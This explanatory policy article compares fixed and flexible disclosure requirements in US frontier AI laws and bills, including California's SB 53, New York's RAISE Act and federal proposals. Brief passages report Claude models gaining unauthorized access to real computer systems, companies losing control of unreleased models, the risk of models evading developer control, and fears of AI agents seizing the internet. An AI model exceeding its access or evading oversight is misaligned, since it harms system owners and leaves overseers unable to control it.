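# Flexible and fixed transparency standards for frontier AI

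## What frontier AI transparency laws require

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish how they assess and manage severe risks. Lawmakers call these systems frontier models, and the American statutes define them as models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Few companies work at that scale; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the best known. A company must publish its approach to severe risks on its website and follow it, and it faces a fine if it misleads the public. For the most part, these laws don't set a level of safety that a model must reach.

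Lawmakers can write a transparency requirement as a fixed rule, which spells out exactly what a developer must disclose and often in what form, or as a flexible standard, which states the duty in general terms so that its content can change as best practice changes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), contains both. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the act made California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. Legislators in New York and Illinois have since borrowed most of its wording, so understanding SB 53 means understanding most American law on the subject.

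### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is state senator Scott Wiener's second, smaller attempt at regulating frontier AI. His first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 and went well beyond disclosure. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the later bill, SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors and adopt safety protocols before training began, including a way to shut the whole system down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated by regulation which models the law covered. Fines would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training,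 and up to 30% for repeat offences.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and wrote that "adaptability is critical" in regulating a technology still in its infancy. He then commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group argued that developers know the most about what their models can do, and it pointed to the tobacco companies, which had kept what they knew about lung cancer from the public. It recommended transparency about risks and the measures taken against them, and a system for reporting incidents. For thresholds such as 10^26 operations, it advised policymakers to keep a way to update the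 numbers and to replace the metric altogether.

Wiener's new bill took up part of this advice. It left out the shutdown requirement, the duties before training and the ban on release. To address opposition from industry, legislators then dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to three definitions each year, which the Legislature can adopt or ignore. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. The final text had weaker provisions for updating the law than the earlier drafts, even though the governor and his experts had both asked for a law that could keep up with the technology.

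### Inside section 22757.12

The disclosure duties are all in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which divides them into two tiers. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer and has light duties. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has most of the duties.

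Nearly all the requirements depend on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which the Committee's analysis gives as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Bias, job losses and misinformation fall outside the disclosure duties unless they reach that scale in one of those ways.

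A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The document has to describe how the developer approaches ten topics:

1. building national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into the framework;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
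3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and test the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make a model work) from theft or tampering;
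8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance, so that the company actually follows these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The words "comply with" turn a company's own description of its practices into an obligation, which the Attorney General can enforce with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. They also give a cautious legal department a reason to keep the description vague, since a developer that promises less is less likely to violate its commitments.

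The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days after the change, so a company can relax a safeguard before explaining why. The section does not define "material", so the company initially decides which changes need a justification.

The transparency report covers a particular model, whereas the framework covers a developer's general practice. The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the supported languages, the output modalities (text, images and so on), the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments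 of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. Developers can put this information in a system card or model card, which companies already publish. The section also encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

Some of the required information is not public. A developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. In published documents, it may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text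 for five years.

Finally, the section bans materially false or misleading public statements. For all frontier developers, the ban covers statements about catastrophic risk from their models and how they manage it. For large ones, it also covers statements about following their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The ban may matter most where the section's other requirements are loosest, because a company has wide freedom over what to describe but cannot describe a test it never ran.

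### Fixed items and open ones

Release date and supported languages are fixed items, which an official can check quickly and which companies will report in comparable form. The requirement to describe "how the developer approaches" its risk thresholds is open-ended. One developer could publish a list of dangerous capabilities, the tests for each and the score at which it will hold a model back, while another could write two paragraphs explaining that its experts weigh the evidence case by case. Both would have described an approach, and nothing in section 22757.12 ranks one above the other. According to the Committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures and has developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. The item on third parties is also open-ended. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to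 Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), reads it as a policy commitment that each company describes for itself, well short of a duty to be audited.

SB 53 is precise mostly about low-stakes details, such as a model's release date and languages, which users could find without any law. For the matters that led the state to legislate, such as dangerous capabilities, safeguards and theft of the weights, the law uses the open-ended verb "approaches". There is a case for this flexibility, since nobody in 2025 could have written a durable list of the right tests. The drawback is that SB 53 accepts existing model cards as compliance. According to the Committee's analysis, these cards already vary widely in detail and depth, which can create a false impression that some models are safer than others.

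Many requirements are partly fixed and partly flexible. The transparency report must include all four summaries, but how much each contains is left open. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes slightly further by requiring large developers to provide the same summaries in a machine-readable format, without standardizing their content.

### Specificity and changeability

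Debates about these laws often conflate specificity with changeability. Specificity is how much of the disclosure is settled before a developer acts. Changeability is how easily the requirement can be changed after its adoption, and by whom. The two properties vary separately. A legislature can give a detailed list to an agency that may revise it within months, or put a vague clause in a statute that goes unamended for a decade. California and New York together provide an example of each combination.

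| | Only the legislature can change it | An agency can change or add to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific** | California's transparency report: release date, languages and five other listed items | New York's disclosure statement: names, addresses, owners and three contacts, plus whatever else the agency requires |
| **Open** | California's safety framework: how the developer "approaches" risk thresholds | New York's safety framework: the same ten topics, with an agency that can make rules about them |

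The New York entries come from the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which she signed on March 27, 2026, brought the act close to SB 53. The ten framework topics are the same, but the New York drafters changed the verb, so a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This wording is firmer than California's but still far from a list of required contents, and it fits poorly with the legislature's own finding that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures".

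The bigger difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act. In rulemaking, an agency issues binding rules under a statute, normally after public notice and comment. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the power broad and says the California agency that oversees SB 53 has nothing comparable. However, the act says the office "may consider" additional publication requirements, and a developer might argue that this is weaker than a power to impose them. The office's authority over the disclosure statement is clearer, because that provision obliges a large developer to supply all the information the office requires.

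The wording of California's open clause is fixed, but practice under it can change at any time because each company may rewrite its framework and has 30 days to explain the change. This gives the flexibility to developers. New York's arrangement moves some of it to a public body, which creates a risk of regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules or their enforcement to serve themselves instead of the public. A drafter who asks only for "a flexible standard" has not specified which of these arrangements they want.

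Numerical thresholds raise the same issue as lists. California's 10^26 threshold is specific, and only a new statute can change it. The European Union's AI Act also sets a threshold, 10^25 operations, as its default test for models that pose "systemic risk". But the California working group highlighted an annex to that act that lets the regulator also consider other evidence, such as a model's measured capabilities or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

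### Where the laws stand in December 2026

The three state laws share their thresholds and most of their structure. The main complication is the timing of the Illinois act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must then file a disclosure statement with the state, but the requirements for a safety framework and a yearly independent audit start a year later. The law firm Cooley gives 2028 as the date for the whole act, which does not match the enacted text. The transparency report requirement has no start date of its own, so it appears to apply from 2027. If so, for a year large developers will have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This will make little difference to companies that already comply in California, but drafters who stagger start dates should check that no duty depends on one that begins later.

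Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. The bill closest to the state statutes is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. As Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the bill would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about those models, write plans for managing severe risks and report safety incidents. They would also have to submit to review by independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess a developer's safety practices.

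The most contested part is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The bill as introduced would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in these areas. On November 19 Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a rewrite that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

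| Jurisdiction | Law or bill | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits start January 1, 2028 |
| European Union | AI Act | In force, with a default threshold of 10^25 operations |
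| United States (federal) | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Not passed; Trahan, a cosponsor, is rewriting it |

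## Why national proposals favour standards that can change

Congress hasn't settled how detailed a federal disclosure law should be, but most people who have drafted national proposals since mid-2025 lean towards keeping today's safety methods out of the law and letting the details develop with the science. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for this more than once, and its version is the easiest to test.

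### Anthropic's 2025 framework

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed a law for the largest developers only. The company mentioned possible cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each developer covered would publish a safety framework and certify that it follows it. The framework would address at least chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from a model acting on its own against its developer's intentions. With each deployment, the developer would also publish a system card summarizing its tests, their results and the safeguards. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Beyond these minimums, the company wanted "flexible, lightweight requirements that can adapt as consensus best practices emerge" among industry, government and others.

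The argument is that a rigid government standard written now would lock in today's methods, when evaluation methods go out of date within months and safety practices are still at an early stage. Another premise is that published frameworks and system cards would give policymakers evidence for deciding whether to regulate further. Anthropic presented the framework as an interim step for the months or years that industry, governments and academics would need to agree on safety standards.

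In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic again argued for flexible standards and asked for a federal law that would not "lock in specific technical approaches". It also said it would keep a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which would stay voluntary and reflect what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. Any company's lawyers might suggest the same split, but it fits poorly with the case for flexible standards. The mandatory document is supposed to follow best practice as it develops, yet Anthropic sets out its view of best practice in the voluntary one.

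### The White House, OpenAI and Congress

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, the White House urges Congress to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards, and not to create "any new federal rulemaking body" for AI. It also wants a "minimally burdensome national standard" to replace state laws that impose undue burdens. This approach is flexible in that companies could revise their own standards whenever they liked, but the framework would not require frontier developers to publish anything, so outsiders would gain no right to see those standards. The administration has since handled testing similarly, finalizing a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August that it had still not published in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

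OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that goes beyond disclosure. It centers on a mandatory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the proposal, concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also warns that the framework's force depends on choices OpenAI leaves to implementation. Any open requirement can likewise turn out weaker than its text suggests if the budget is too small.

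The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, argued in June for an earlier and broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they wrote that the framework must be durable enough to survive changes of Congress and administration and should avoid a one-size-fits-all approach that would slow innovation. The FRONTIER Act followed in July and turned one part of that draft into legislative text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

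Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the fullest defense of the bill's flexibility. He considers keeping today's technical standards out of the statute one of the bill's best features, because criteria that suit current models will become "at best quantitatively misguided and at worst non-applicable". The model itself might even stop being the right thing to regulate, if most of the risk comes to depend on how customers adapt it. Under the bill, licensed IVOs would judge whether the largest developers' practices are adequate. King wants outside experts to make this judgment, whereas Anthropic's 2025 approach left the content of the standards to developers until a consensus emerged.

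The Senate's main disclosure bill is the AI Systems Transparency Act, which Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced in September. According to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, companies would have to disclose what data their models collect, their safeguards for children and adults, and their measures against misuse and dangerous operation. These topics are fixed, but companies would update their disclosures for each new model or substantial change rather than on a set schedule. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these requirements.

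In an earlier letter, published by Senator Katie Britt's office, the same four senators called model and system cards the closest thing AI has to nutrition labels and said current best practices needed reassessment. The comparison is a better argument for fixed rules than for flexible ones, since shoppers rely on labels having the same rows to compare two boxes of cereal.

### How quickly evaluation methods date

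Anthropic's July 2025 proposal claims that evaluation methods become outdated within months, but it gives no examples. The claim is most plausible for capability benchmarks, which score models on sets of hard problems. Once the best models all score near the top, the benchmark no longer shows which is better, so a law requiring developers to publish their scores on a particular benchmark could soon produce little useful information.

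Safety tests serve different purposes from capability benchmarks, though. A developer that tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen hopes for a low score, because that suggests it can release the model without heavy safeguards. Once models score highly, the test can no longer rule out the danger, but the public would still want to know the result. Tests of safeguards, meanwhile, become outdated because attackers find new tricks. The speed at which models master capability benchmarks is therefore only indirect evidence of how long safety evaluations stay useful.

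Safeguards can also become outdated. One way to supervise a model is to read the reasoning it writes out as it works, but this helps only as long as that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. A law that named this method as the approved safeguard would lose its value if later models solved hard problems without writing out their reasoning. But the public would also lose something if a flexible standard let developers quietly drop the method when they had nothing equally good to replace it.

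All this supports a narrower conclusion than Anthropic's. The questions that a reader needs answered change slowly, even if the tests change quickly. In 2025 it would have made sense to require a developer to state which dangers it tested for, how it tested for them, what it found, and what result would have stopped the release. That requirement still makes sense, even if every test is new.

The premise is also a problem for the mechanism Anthropic proposed. The company expects evaluation methods to last for months, and agreement on standards to take months to years. If both estimates are right, a method may be outdated before everyone has agreed on it, and a standard that waits for consensus will lag behind practice. Something else would have to keep the requirement current, such as an official with the power to revise it.

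### Immature practices and premature rules

The second premise, that safety practices are immature, is hard to dispute. It is a good reason not to tell developers how to make a model safe. It is a much weaker reason not to tell them what to disclose, and the clearest demonstration comes from someone who accepts the premise. Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute, has Congress find that prescriptive regulation of technology development is inappropriate while the technology is "nascent". Yet he then lists twelve topics for a safety framework, and many are more exacting than SB 53's ten. Developers would have to describe:

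- how they measure each danger threshold, and what they will do when a model reaches it;
- the limits of their own evaluations;
- how far outsiders could reproduce the results;
- the criteria a model must meet before they proceed;
- which executive is accountable, and how they keep the people who evaluate models separate from the people who build products.

None of this requires a mature science. A developer without acceptance criteria would have to invent some or publish a framework that obviously lacks them, and readers would learn something either way.

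Anthropic's account also suggests the field is less immature than the premise implies. In the July 2025 proposal, the company says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted approaches similar to its own. Legislators seem to have found that common ground useful. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that modest approaches mirroring industry practice became law, while the most pro-regulatory ones failed to gain traction. Flexible wording may be popular partly because it passes, which is a good reason for a legislator to choose it but is unrelated to the state of the science.

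The third premise is that a premature rule locks in poor methods. King points out an example in the FRONTIER Act itself. The bill defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold and lets the official in charge raise the number but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, the most dangerous new models could fall outside the law. King would allow changes in both directions and add a second trigger based on capability benchmarks, which Commerce would choose and update.

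His fix keeps the specific number but makes it easier to change, which suggests that lock-in comes more from rules being hard to change than from their being specific. People who worry about lock-in should therefore want a regulator with rulemaking power, but many don't. The White House opposes a new rulemaking body. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that companies might welcome a federal standard but be wary of FTC rulemaking, at a time when critics accuse the agency of politicization. So part of the case for flexibility is distrust of whoever would write the rules. Drafters should take that distrust seriously, but it calls for remedies such as limits on the agency's discretion, which differ from those needed to keep up with fast-moving science.

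Lock-in also has an upside. Anthropic says its proposed law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their frameworks as models get more capable or competition gets fiercer. But a law worded like California's only requires developers to have a framework, and they can still weaken its content.

### Whether disclosure gave legislators evidence

Events in 2026 partly supported the fourth premise. The politics moved quickly, and by mid-September Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But advocates mostly cited evidence of things that had gone wrong. Anthropic, for example, had reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations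 cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers in a September 16 letter to Senate leaders.

The letter's signatories complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies followed best practices or even their own commitments. The letter does not cite any developer's safety framework or system card as evidence. One letter from advocates is not enough to show what persuaded senators, but it suggests that reports of specific events inform later laws more than descriptions of a company's approach, which are what flexible standards leave most open.

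### Critics who want more, and critics who want less

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the most detailed alternative in March, two days before the White House framework. Her discussion draft is 291 pages long, while the administration's framework is four, according to Holland & Knight's *White House Releases A National Policy Framework For Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Steptoe says the draft includes a duty of care for chatbot developers, bias audits, mandatory reports on jobs lost to AI, restrictions on AI companions for minors and new rights for private parties to sue. Steptoe calls the draft more prescriptive and more focused on enforcement than the White House framework.

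The draft has a flexible element too. Its duty of care is about as open as a legal requirement gets, since courts decide case by case what reasonable care means. It differs from Anthropic's 2025 proposal in who decides what the standard requires and what happens to a company that fails to meet it. Blackburn would leave much of that decision to judges and plaintiffs, whereas Anthropic's proposal left it to developers and a future consensus. Her draft also covers much more than catastrophic risk, so it is less useful than its length suggests to someone drafting a framework requirement for frontier models.

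A House bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set disclosure requirements for foundation models, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*. These are the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. The sponsors want the requirements to cover summaries of training data, the computing power used in training, and precautions on subjects such as elections, health care and biological weapons. Congress would choose the topics and leave the details to the FTC, which answers the objection that standards written into law are hard to change, without letting companies decide what to disclose.

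Advocates of binding safety duties have the more basic objection that even a better disclosure rule would only describe a problem that nobody has to fix. The coalition behind the September letter wants the government to set standards that are "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" and to require independent audits. The best reply is that officials can't write a good safety standard without knowing what works, and that disclosure is how they would find out. That reply has become less persuasive since July 2025, when Anthropic could call disclosure a stopgap, because developers' own models broke into other people's systems over the following year.

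R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* supports a "light-touch" federal policy built on existing regulators and industry-led standards. In late September, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised steady hands but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The same day, he and President Trump previewed an industry self-policing pact. Questions about enforcement remained because the text was unreleased, according to Gold and Talcott's *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (2026).

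The case for light regulation doesn't always favour flexible wording. R Street also asks for clarity, and in its child safety recommendations the White House warns Congress against ambiguous standards and open-ended liability. A company that wants to know exactly when it has complied may prefer a short, fixed list of requirements to a general duty that an unfriendly official can reinterpret.

### How the proponents moved in 2026

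Anthropic was among the first to move away from its own 2025 position. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He described political institutions as slow and wrote that AI models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He used the speed of this progress to argue for more government power. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

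The Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic released alongside the essay gives officials a larger role in keeping requirements current. An agency would review at least once a year which developers the law covers, and its rulemaking could "potentially" keep guidance up to date, with safeguards against too much discretion. The government could also block deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft and calls it sharply different from OpenAI's, which came out eight days earlier.

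In June the US administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports. There was no statutory test for developers to meet, so they were subject to officials' decisions instead. Few developers probably wanted that kind of flexibility.

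That episode may help explain the draft bill that Politico published on October 16, which Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Its disclosure duties resemble those in state laws. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists the bill's provisions, including safety frameworks, transparency reports for new models, whistleblower protections and reports of critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce, assess developers periodically and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

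The blocking power was narrow. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

These figures match SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but they have a different legal effect. In California they determine which risks a developer must write about, so if a figure is high, the public loses some information. In Anthropic's draft they determine when the government may act. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that officials could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or about AI-powered fraud.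 Drafters who borrow a definition from a disclosure law should check what it will trigger in the new law.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft had stronger transparency provisions than the FRONTIER Act, but weaker enforcement and broader preemption. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "pretty reasonable" and liked its provisions on auditors' access to information, but found its rulemaking powers "almost nonexistent" compared with the FRONTIER Act's. Bullock added that someone who takes safety seriously might still want weaker powers if they didn't trust the executive branch, since a president could use rulemaking or an emergency shutdown against a company he disliked.

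Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June ideas into legislative language because policymakers had wanted to see them in that form. He said it left out some things the company wants, including ideas on pacing AI development that were too new to turn into law. He agreed that parts needed improvement and promised to revise the preemption clause. He defended sending blocking requests through a court, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Mowshowitz, who reproduced the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that a bill in circulation shows what its author is asking for, so it was a bad sign that Anthropic had offered this one as a starting point. Cimino's answer fairly describes how drafts get written, but it doesn't explain why the trigger was so much higher than the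 June framework implied.

Amodei had already gone further in public than the draft. CNA reports that in September he urged AI companies to slow down because he feared that AI agents working together might seize the whole internet in six months to a year. The pacing ideas that Cimino considered too new for the draft come from an essay by Amodei. Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "negative forces".

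| Proposal | Main duty on developers | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's transparency framework, July 2025 | Publish a safety framework and system cards | Nobody |
| White House framework, March 2026 | None specific to frontier models | Nobody |
| OpenAI's federal framework, June 2026 | Submit to CAISI's evaluation before release | Nobody |
| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, June 2026 | Undergo independent evaluation | The government, at deployment |
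| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; the largest also retain an IVO | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| AI Systems Transparency Act, September 2026 | Disclose data collection and safeguards | Nobody; the FTC enforces disclosure |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Publish frameworks and reports; undergo independent evaluation | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

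### Whether transparency alone is still the proposal

Anthropic and OpenAI do not consider disclosure enough on its own. Among the national proposals, support for disclosure alone now comes mainly from the four sponsors of the AI Systems Transparency Act. Elsewhere, disclosure has become one part of a larger package, which changes what a drafter needs from it.

One change is in when developers would need to report. A system card published at deployment can inform customers and researchers, but it comes too late for an official deciding whether to stop a training run. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. To use that power well, the Secretary would need reports from developers much earlier, and probably in confidence.

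A test that decides whether a model may go on sale also needs more precise wording than a disclosure rule. A developer that faces a ban will contest every undefined term in court, and a judge will want to know exactly what the company had to show and whether it showed it. The case for loose wording therefore does not hold up for release tests. The 2025 case for changeable standards does, and it is stronger here because evaluation methods change fast. An outdated disclosure item only adds useless material to a report, whereas an outdated release test can clear a dangerous model or hold back a safe one, so these tests need regular updating.

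## Deciding how specific each requirement should be

One law may contain both disclosure items and release tests, so drafters have to decide separately how specific to make each requirement. Legal scholars developed ways to make this choice long before frontier AI existed, and most of their reasoning applies to it.

### The cost of writing a rule and of reading a standard

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules and standards by who works out what the law requires, and when. Under a rule, officials gather the information in advance, decide what companies must do and write it down. Under a standard, officials leave most of this work undone, so each company has to work out what the law requires when the question comes up, usually by paying lawyers. If there is a dispute, a regulator or court works it out again.

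A rule therefore costs more to write than a standard but less to apply each time. The government pays for the writing only once, so which is cheaper depends largely on how often the requirement is applied. A speed limit governs millions of journeys a day, and having every driver take advice on what speed is reasonable would cost far more than setting the limit. If a requirement applies to only two companies, once a year, a government could easily spend more on drafting a detailed rule than the rule would ever save them.

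Kaplow's second point is that companies are more likely to follow a rule than a standard, because they can easily find out what a rule requires, while a court decides what a standard requires only after they have acted. A developer that can't tell whether a regulator expects to see its failed test runs will probably leave them out.

Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the question of how much detail to include. A fixed rule can run to one line or fifty pages. Critics who call fixed rules crude are often comparing a simple rule with a sophisticated standard, when they could compare that standard with a sophisticated rule. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997), an encyclopedia entry, again treats precision as a separate topic.

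Kaplow's comparison assumes that everyone's costs are known. In practice, a developer knows what a disclosure would cost it and an official mostly doesn't, so an open standard lets the developer argue that a fuller account would be impractical.

### Clarity, ease of application and fit

Nine years earlier, Diver split precision into three qualities in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*. A rule is clear if its words have well-defined and widely accepted meanings. Diver called this "transparency", which means something else in AI law. A rule is easy to apply if people can use it in a real case without much effort. It fits its purpose if following it produces the behaviour the drafter wanted.

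His example is a rule for retiring airline pilots. The regulator wants pilots to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of training a replacement. Diver compared three drafts:

- Nobody may fly after turning 60. This is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds many safe pilots and may keep some unsafe ones.
- Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. This sounds close to the regulator's purpose, but readers will disagree about what it means.
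- Nobody may fly whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on match certain combinations in a set of tables. This may sort pilots accurately, but using it is laborious.

One compromise is to keep "unreasonable risk" and list factors to consider, such as age and alertness. Diver thought such lists add little clarity unless the law says what each factor means and how much it counts. SB 53's list of ten framework topics has the same weakness.

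Diver compared drafts by four criteria: how many people comply, how often the rule catches the wrong cases or misses the right ones, how much effort it takes to write, and how much effort it takes to apply. Which criterion matters most depends on the requirement. Clear wording matters most for violations that are easy to conceal, because vague wording would also give the violator an excuse. When a misclassified case does serious harm, a flexible or intricate formula is worth the extra effort. Large and divided bodies such as legislatures tend to choose vague wording because their members then have to agree on less. That may help explain why SB 53 uses the word "approaches".

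The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies, generally favours precision. It once urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to state its policies as rules "to the maximum feasible extent". Diver, who based his article partly on a report for the Conference, concluded more cautiously that the best degree of precision "varies from rule to rule".

Diver also sketched a way to measure the three qualities, in which a sample of the rule's audience applies it to hypothetical cases. Agreement among their answers measures clarity, agreement with the drafter's intended answers measures fit, and the time they take measures ease of application. He considered this an expensive proxy, but the audience for a frontier AI law is small, so an agency could send a draft clause and a mock set of test results to each covered company's legal team and ask what the company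 would publish. If the answers differ widely, the clause needs more work.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agency must decide how developers should disclose the results of their safety tests. It could write a fixed template and revise it twice a year as tests change, at $3 million per revision. Or it could adopt a general standard and spend $1 million a year writing guidance and answering companies' questions. Working out what to disclose costs a developer $50,000 per report under the template and $250,000 under the standard.

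The template costs the agency $5 million more each year than the standard but saves $200,000 per report. It is therefore cheaper overall only if there are more than 25 reports a year ($5 million / $200,000).

| Case | Calculation ($ million) | Break-even, reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two revisions a year | (6 − 1) / 0.2 | 25 |
| One revision a year | (3 − 1) / 0.2 | 10 |
| One revision every two years | (1.5 − 1) / 0.2 | 2.5 |
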